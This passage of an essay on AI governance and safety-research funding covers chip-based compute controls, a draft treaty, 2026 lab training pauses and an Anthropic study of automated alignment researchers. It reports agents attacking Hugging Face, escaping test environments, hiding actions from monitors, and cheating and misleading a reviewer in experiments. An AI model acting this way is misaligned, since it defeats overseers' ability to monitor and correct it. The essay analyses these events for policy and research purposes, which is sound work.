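The caps would be easier to enforce if controls were built into the chips. Many phones already contain a secret key that lets the hardware accept only approved software. Aguirre proposes similar features for AI chips, supervised by a "governor", which could be the manufacturer or a public body.

The governor could find a chip by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Each chip could also carry a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. The governor could also license computing in small amounts, so that a model would stop working if the governor withheld the next licence.

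A limit on computing comes closer to Taleb's capped loss than a test record does, because the limit holds whatever the model does. But it doesn't prevent losses that take very little computing to cause, such as an emptied bank account.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful. They describe remote methods as at an early stage and think owners could probably get around them, for example by not installing updates. They would therefore send inspectors to the chips, which requires finding the chips first.

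### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have written a full draft of an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft sets much lower limits than Aguirre's plan.

| Computing used in training | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No rule based on computing | No rule based on computing |
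| 10²² to 10²⁴ | No rule based on computing | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | No rule based on computing | Prohibited |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Developer must report it | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁷ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would forbid anyone to train another model with that much compute. Other proposals set similar limits but would let a single international laboratory exceed them. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of such proposals, mentions one with a limit of 10²³ FLOP and another, by Miotti and a co-author, with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

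The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, less than one chip could replace those 16 after three years, and inspectors can't watch every computer. So they would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. They think banning research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on chips useless.

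The draft would largely spare narrow AI. It has explicit exceptions for safe systems built for one application, such as self-driving cars, and it would let people go on using existing models. Allowing existing models leaves a large gap for a barbell strategy. The draft restricts how developers make new models, so the wholesaler could keep its purchasing agent, which runs on an old one. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when it runs, governments must control its use as well as its training. They designed the draft to stop development before that point.

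They present the draft as a way to carry out the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. The statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. This reverses the burden of proof, as Taleb and his co-authors recommend for risks of ruin. But like ControlAI's bill, it forbids one extreme and still allows the fragile middle.

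### Where things stood in December 2026

No government had adopted anything like these plans by December 2026. The strictest limits on advanced agents that year were those developers placed on themselves, and most were brief.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August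 2026).

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found unknown software flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The pause evidently improved security, but outsiders can't tell by how much. METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both groups it had repaired the faults affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

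Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed more lasting measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, which a company can do alone, and OpenAI promised to match it. Coordination requires other companies to take part. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police".

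Binding law mostly requires companies to disclose information. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes laws in California and New York that make leading developers publish their policies on catastrophic risk. The European Union goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Article 93 of its AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power applies to individual models on the European market, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any decision to sell them in Europe. Aguirre complains that the Act doesn't treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, exempts military AI and does little about development elsewhere.

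The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. In September they agreed to exchange views on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American official, suggested in the same report that these modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows.

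In November, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of the other measures forbids a class of agents. This one comes closest, since it would rule out a weapon that chose its targets with nobody in charge. But "involved" could mean as little as pressing an approval button, and the agreement doesn't cover civilian agents.

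### How much leakage a ban can tolerate

Even under a real prohibition, some people would go on running agents illegally. They would have little reason to accept supervision, so a ban could in principle replace supervised agents with more dangerous ones. A simple calculation shows when that would make the ban worse than legal, supervised use.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard is 0.1 percent per year in a world with only bounded tools and 2 percent in a world that also has legal, supervised agents. If all those agents kept running illegally and unsupervised after a ban, they would add 5 percentage points to the 0.1. Let L be the leakage, the share of agent activity that continues despite the ban, and suppose that the added hazard is proportional to L. The hazard under the ban is then 0.1 + 5L percent, so the ban is safer if L is below (2 − 0.1)/5, or 38 percent.

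The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Ban is safer if leakage is below |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Tools have a hazard of 1% | 20% |
| Supervised agents have a hazard of 4% | 78% |
| Supervised agents have a hazard of 1% | 18% |
| Supervised agents have a hazard of 0.5% | 8% |
| Illegal agents have a hazard of 10% | 19% |
| Illegal agents have a hazard of 2.5% | 76% |

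Someone who trusts supervision should prefer a ban only if it is nearly watertight, while someone who thinks supervision achieves little can accept a leaky one. The acceptable level of leakage may also change over time. If people learn from small failures and cut the hazard of supervised agents by a fifth each year, the hazard falls to about 0.66 percent after five years, and the ban is then preferable only if leakage stays below 11 percent. If agents become dangerous faster than people learn, that limit rises.

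Some agents would run unsupervised even if agents were legal, which helps the case for a ban. If a tenth of agents did, the hazard under legalization would be about 2.3 percent, and a ban would be safer with leakage of up to 44 percent.

The most doubtful assumption is that danger grows in proportion to leakage. If one hidden project could do as much harm as a whole illegal industry, the share of activity that continues would matter less than the chance that at least one project escapes detection. Suppose ten groups try to break the ban and each has a 5 percent chance of avoiding detection. On average only 5 percent of the activity survives, but the chance that at least one group succeeds is 40 percent, which is just enough to make the ban the more dangerous policy.

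On the other hand, a hidden project would have trouble getting chips, so its agents might be much weaker. If illegal agents added only 1 percent even when everyone broke the law, the ban would be safer at any level of leakage. Controls on chips could therefore make illegal projects rarer and the remaining ones less capable. Both effects would fade as the necessary hardware got cheaper.

A ban can also pass this test and still leave a lot of danger. With 10 percent leakage, the hazard is 0.6 percent per year, and the chance of surviving 50 years is 74 percent. That is about twice the 36 percent for supervised agents, but well short of the 95 percent for a ban with no leakage.

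### Military disadvantage

A government that gives up agents may face another that has kept them. In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Winter and Bullock write that limits on AI in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

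Aguirre replies that no country can win such a race, because nobody could control a superintelligence. The race would only determine which country it took over first. He adds that an American crash programme would push China into starting its own. He wants the American government to spend the money on his Apollo-scale security programme instead, which he says would strengthen the country without threatening anyone's control.

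This reply works well for superintelligence if he is right that it would be uncontrollable, but it is much weaker for ordinary agents. An army with supervised hacking agents would probably have a real advantage over one without them, and its generals would know it. The ban version of the barbell requires governments to give up the whole class of open-ended agents, which they can already use. They may therefore find it harder to accept than a ban on superintelligence, which they have never had.

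Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. To make it acceptable, they would let each power verify the other's compliance through its own intelligence services as well as through inspectors. But verification only helps if it leaves enough time to respond. A country that kept its chips could abandon the agreement and start training quickly. If everyone dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose much of the AI they already use. The draft agreement keeps the chips, which brings back the separation problem, because the hardware that makes bounded tools useful also shortens the warning before someone builds something more dangerous.

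### Who would control the controls

Whoever ran these controls could switch off the world's AI chips, which would give them enormous power. Aguirre concedes that within a country his system would look a lot like nationalising computing, but he thinks this would be safer than letting a government take over the most powerful AI. The chips could report only how much computing they did, without revealing data or models, and several authorities could share control of them. If a chip needed signatures from three of five governments to run, no single government could shut it down, but any three could.

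The draft treaty is more intrusive, because its inspectors would also watch researchers. Scher and colleagues expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

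That comparison is fair for a ban on superintelligence. Without a ban on supervised agents, however, thousands of ordinary companies would run agents of moderate ability. Power could then be fairly widely spread, and the system enforcing a ban might well concentrate it. A broader ban therefore needs stronger safeguards against its own enforcers.

### Building the capacity first

Winter and Bullock would postpone the decision. They think that AI may transform society within ten years, but that nobody can yet say which dangers it will bring or which rules would help. Governments regulate badly when they guess, and bad rules are hard to remove. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less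 than $6 million.

They therefore want governments to prepare to restrict AI without yet doing so. Companies would report test results and security measures to a government office, and outside auditors would check them. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers, even if nobody had broken a rule. Regulators would hire experts, test models themselves and keep their definitions up to date. They could also write rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. The burden on industry would be small. One abandoned American proposal would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. Because the stakes are so high, Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on such preparation, even if any given measure had a 95 percent chance of wasting the money.

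This resembles buying an option, since the government pays a known price for the ability to act later. But an option is worthless if it expires before the holder uses it. Scher and colleagues argue that this could easily happen, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. As chips spread, governments may also build secret facilities that inspectors would struggle to find. If the first clear evidence of danger is the ruin itself, preparation won't help. The incidents of 2026 were visible and survivable, which suggests that governments may get some warning, though perhaps not enough.

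The two sides are closer on what to do first. Aguirre's plan includes standards for measuring and reporting computing, and Scher and colleagues propose a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, but they invite people who want one to support capacity-building in the meantime.

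The leakage figures suggest this is sound advice. Suppose a government with poor information bans agents now and half the activity continues, making the hazard 2.6 percent per year. The chance of surviving ten years is then 77 percent. If the government instead allows supervised agents for three years while it builds the capacity to enforce a ban, and then imposes one with 10 percent leakage, the chance is 90 percent. If it bans agents at once and builds the same capacity over the same three years, the chance is 89 percent. On these assumptions, building the capacity to enforce a ban matters far more than whether the ban starts now or in three years.

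## Barbells in AI safety research

Nobody can decide how AI as a whole divides its resources, but anyone with a budget for safety research can decide how to divide that budget. A funder following a barbell strategy would put some of the money into dependable work that will probably produce something useful for existing AI systems. Most of the rest would go to speculative projects that will probably fail but would matter enormously if they worked. Projects that fit neither description would get little. Calling this a barbell is again an interpretation, since funders generally describe their programmes in other terms.

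### What funders pay for

Many current grants look dependable. The AI Safety Fund has given 11 recipients more than $5 million for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect agents that secretly work against the people in charge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes another programme, which gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how to protect systems such as hospitals and financial markets as they adopt AI.

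Some long shots have received far more. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, obtained C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to develop its Scientist AI, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Resolution, a non-profit that started in June 2026, has a $160 million grant from the charity Coefficient Giving. It hopes either to give people better grounds for confidence in alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) or to find out why alignment is hard. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant the charity's biggest yet for technical AI safety, Pirate Wires (2026) reported.

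The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created, is harder to place on the barbell. It has awarded £27 million to 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. The fields include economics, cryptography and computational complexity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications. Complexity theory sounds speculative, but AISI also judged applications on feasibility and on whether anyone could act on the results, which favours more dependable proposals.

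Others would sort these grants differently. If agents soon learn to evade monitors, Apollo's project was always a long shot. Resolution isn't really a single bet, since the job notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* mentions dividing its capital "across a portfolio of research bets".

The middle of the barbell might include a project that slightly improves how well people can predict a model's behaviour, with no promise of a finished product and no expectation that it will solve alignment. In *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI, with grants that could exceed $5 million. Someone following a strict barbell strategy would leave much of this work to others.

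These examples don't have the proportions of Taleb's portfolio. Resolution's grant is roughly 30 times the AI Safety Fund's whole round, though companies and governments also pay for a lot of testing that doesn't appear in grant announcements.

### Diversification, hits and barbells

Diversification across assumptions is one of three ideas about dividing a research budget that people often merge. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2017) argues that different teams should work under different assumptions, because safety researchers disagree about what future AI will be like and nobody knows who is right. Researchers can learn a lot by testing present systems if future AI resembles them, but otherwise they may have to work out from first principles what would make a system safe.

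On this view, a project can be worth funding even if most experts think it is mistaken. Krakovna gives the example of MIRI, whose research was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also suggests funders could reject weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. That would make it harder for reviewers to give all the money to ideas like their own.

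Another idea is to aim for rare but very large successes. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that Open Philanthropy, his organisation, would support work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He argues that a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. He points to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution and may have saved over a billion people from starvation. At an Open Philanthropy event in 2017, he compared hits-based giving to venture capital, where one enormous success can pay for nine failures.

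A barbell adds a safe end and a rule against the middle.

| | Diversification | Hits-based giving | Barbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Cover the assumptions that might be true | Do the most expected good | Survive, and keep a chance of large gains |
| Does it need a safe end? | No | No | Yes |
| Would it fund a moderately risky project? | Yes, if the project covers a neglected assumption | Yes, if its expected value is high enough | No |

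A funder can follow one of these ideas without the others. Ten long shots based on the same theory could be hits-based giving with no diversification. A budget spread evenly over safe, moderate and wild projects could be well diversified without being a barbell.

### Why independence matters

Suppose a funder backs ten projects, each with a 5 percent chance of success. If the projects are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 40 percent. But suppose they all depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being true, and they all succeed if it is true and fail if it isn't. Then the chance of at least one success is only 5 percent, the same as for a single project.

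Most real cases are somewhere in between. In every row of this table, each of the ten projects has a 5 percent chance of success overall.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that each project works if it is | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The average number of successes is 0.5 in all five rows, so a funder who cared only about expected value and thought each success did the same amount of good would have no reason to prefer the top row. But a second method for controlling dangerous AI would probably add much less than the first, so it makes sense to pay for independence.

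The table also supports Krakovna's point about unpopular assumptions. In the row where the shared assumption has a 10 percent chance of being true, an eleventh project that shares it would raise the chance of success by about 0.005 percentage points. A project based on an unrelated assumption would raise it by 1.8 points, even with only a 2 percent chance of succeeding. OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. It wants outside researchers to do "uncorrelated" work in case the dominant methods stop working as AI systems grow.

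Projects with unrelated ideas can still depend on the same money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder for now. A fall in AI share prices could cut dependable and speculative research at the same time, which would break the separation that a barbell needs. LawZero is less exposed to this risk because its money comes from two governments.

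### Losses larger than the budget

Most safety research seems to meet the condition that losses are capped. If a theorist spends £450,000 and proves nothing, the funder loses only that amount. Funders can lower the cap by paying in stages. Resolution's grant, for example, includes a firm commitment of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

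The cap on losses fails when safety research makes AI more capable in dangerous ways. In 2017 Krakovna listed, as one approach to safety, using human feedback to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, such as doing a backflip. Developers later used this kind of training to turn language models into chat products that millions of people wanted. The training made the models better behaved, but it also helped create the market that now funds more powerful ones. The net effect, good or bad, was far larger than the cost of the research.

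The danger is clearer in cybersecurity, where the skills that help a model find and fix flaws can also help it attack unpatched systems. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. One suggested question is whether training can improve defensive skills much more than offensive ones. If such an experiment went wrong and someone released the resulting model, the harm could far exceed $50,000.

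Research that makes an AI system safer can still increase the total danger if the company building the system underestimates the risk. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 2 percent. The true chance is 10 percent, but the company estimates 5 percent, so it waits. Safety researchers then fix several faults, which lowers the true chance to 6 percent and the estimate to 1 percent. The company releases the system, and the public faces a 6 percent risk instead of none. If the company had been going to release the system anyway, the same research would have reduced the risk from 10 percent to 6 percent.

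*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is mainly about false confidence. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to align their successors. The agents might sabotage the work, or they and their human colleagues might find no solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more that honest agents could produce research with serious errors that nobody detects. The developer would then go ahead with an unsafe system, believing it was aligned.

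A long-shot research project is fairly safe to fund if it fails openly, but may not be if it appears to succeed, because people might rely on a flawed result. A careful funder would pay a separate team to look for flaws in any apparent success before anyone relied on it.

### What dependable research protects

Dependable safety research doesn't guarantee survival the way cash guarantees an investor's capital. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit whose founders include cryptographers, says testing is crucial for finding failures but can't show that important kinds of failure are absent. RESI has an interest in this argument because it wants to develop formal guarantees instead, but a monitor that catches every known trick may still miss a new one.

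Better monitoring can still reduce the hazard. If dependable research cuts it from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent, the chance of surviving 50 years rises from 36 to 47 percent. This is a large benefit, and perhaps the best that money can buy, but it doesn't limit the worst-case loss, even if such work gets 90 percent of the research budget.

The investor in Taleb's barbell creates his own risk by buying speculative securities, so he can limit it by buying fewer. A funder of AI safety research faces a risk that AI companies have created, and it stays the same size even if she spends nothing. Her position is closer to that of Universa's clients, who hold a large risky portfolio and buy small convex bets to protect it. But a put option pays by contract when the market crashes, and alignment research has no similar guarantee of working when it is needed.

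So the research version has no safe asset in Taleb's sense. One would have to come from outside the research budget, such as from a restriction on dangerous systems.

### Large gains and many funders

Long shots in alignment could well be convex. If somebody found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving people, every developer could use it, and the benefit might be thousands of times the cost of the research. Failed projects can also be useful. Resolution counts evidence that alignment is hard among its aims. Such evidence could be very valuable if it persuaded developers or governments to wait, but it would change little if they carried on.

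How often hits occur is much less clear. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, written by an admirer of GiveWell's more cautious approach, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to get it done. The answer matters a great deal for a barbell. If ten independent bets each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. If each has only a 0.5 percent chance, that falls to about 5 percent. People who judge long shots have few past successes to learn from, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

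The remaining condition, that one holder controls the split between safe and risky work, is true of each budget but not of the whole field. This may not matter much if funders take account of one another. OpenAI says that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs their largest models, while outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans. If companies already pay for plenty of dependable work, a charity could reasonably spend everything on long shots, and the field would still be balanced. But the charity would then depend on work it doesn't control, and a company under pressure could cut its testing without consulting the charity.

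### The case for the middle

A medium-risk research project rarely carries a hidden risk of ruin, unlike the medium-risk securities that Taleb avoids. If the project fails, the funder loses the grant, as she would with a long shot. The fragile middle is a worry for agents that companies deploy, but mostly not for research projects. The exception is a moderately good result that people mistake for a complete solution.

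Without the danger of ruin, the only reason to avoid the middle is that it might do less good per dollar. It sometimes does, for instance when a project repeats what a company would have done anyway. But this is doubtful as a general rule, because long shots often depend on ordinary work by other people. A theorist who wants to prove that a model is honest needs a usable definition of honesty, a way to test the idea on real models, and colleagues who know how to train them. Incremental projects supply much of this.

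Krakovna's essay also contains a direct argument against leaving the middle of the barbell empty. One of the neglected assumptions she lists is that future AI will be moderately similar to present systems. A funder who supported only tests of current models and theories about entirely new ones would not cover that possibility, which may well be the most likely of the three.

Long shots may also succeed too late. Suppose each of the ten independent projects needs eight years, and there is a 50 percent chance that dangerous systems arrive before then. The chance that at least one project succeeds in time falls from about 40 percent to about 20 percent. Adding more eight-year projects cannot raise it above 50 percent, because they all share the same deadline. A project that could reduce the danger somewhat within two years might then be the better choice.

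People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have a good reason to fund the middle of the barbell. Those who expect it in several decades have more reason to start slow, speculative work now, because it may be impossible to speed up later. Nobody knows which group is right, so a funder could diversify across timelines too, supporting some projects that would produce results in two years and others that need twenty.

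### Anthropic's automated researchers

All this assumes the current cost of research. In August 2026, a study from Anthropic suggested that some of it could become much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in other AI models, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

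For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could read about one another's results before trying again. They weren't allowed to use test data or copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations before each run.

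Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third would score 40 percent instead of 57. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

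Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers given up to eight hours each to propose a method produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was uneven because the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winner's score, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

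Anthropic's most striking comparison is on deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, and Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at only 20 percent.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day.

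Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to how a company might use such agents. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent. But the test covered only the ten chosen faults, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

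A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models might not.

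### Whether cheaper research changes the mix

The study is good evidence about problems that people already know how to measure. An earlier version on Anthropic's website was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title is more modest on this point. The faults that matter most for survival may be so new or rare that no test for them exists, and Chen and colleagues note that agents then have nothing to improve against.

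Cheaper dependable research could leave more money for long shots. Suppose a funder with $10 million spends $8 million on dependable research and $2 million on ten long shots at $200,000 each. If automation halves the cost of the dependable research, the funder can buy the same amount for $4 million and pay for 30 long shots. If each long shot has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 40 to 79 percent.

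That calculation assumes the 30 bets are independent, but bets that agents choose may not be. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, taken from published research, and on power seeking, 95 percent did. If the funder let similar agents pick all 30 bets, and every bet relied on one assumption with a 10 percent chance of being true, the chance that any would succeed could be no higher than 10 percent.

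Chen and colleagues pushed the agents towards less familiar ideas by rejecting proposals that another model judged unoriginal. In the simulated conversations, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Starting the agents from different human ideas didn't improve their scores. But those scores measured progress on known tests, and variety in long shots matters mainly because the known tests may be the wrong ones.

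Human attention may then become scarcer than money. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described people as the bottleneck, with many more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If agents take over improving scores, people can spend more time deciding what to measure and choosing bets that rest on different assumptions.

Researchers will also have more to check. If one result in 100 contains a serious error that reviewers miss, a field that produces 50 results a year will publish one such error every two years on average, while one that produces 2,000 will publish 20 a year. Part of the saving should therefore go towards repeating experiments and looking for mistakes, especially where a developer plans to rely on the result.

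Cheap agents also weaken the case against funding ordinary research, the middle of the barbell. Their successes were mostly incremental improvements to published methods, made over many attempts. In one experiment on sycophancy, the agents closed 29 percent of the gap with a literature survey and 21 percent when Chen and colleagues removed it. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if the drop is real, agents like these depend on ordinary research, and a funder who stopped paying for it would eventually leave them with less to build on.
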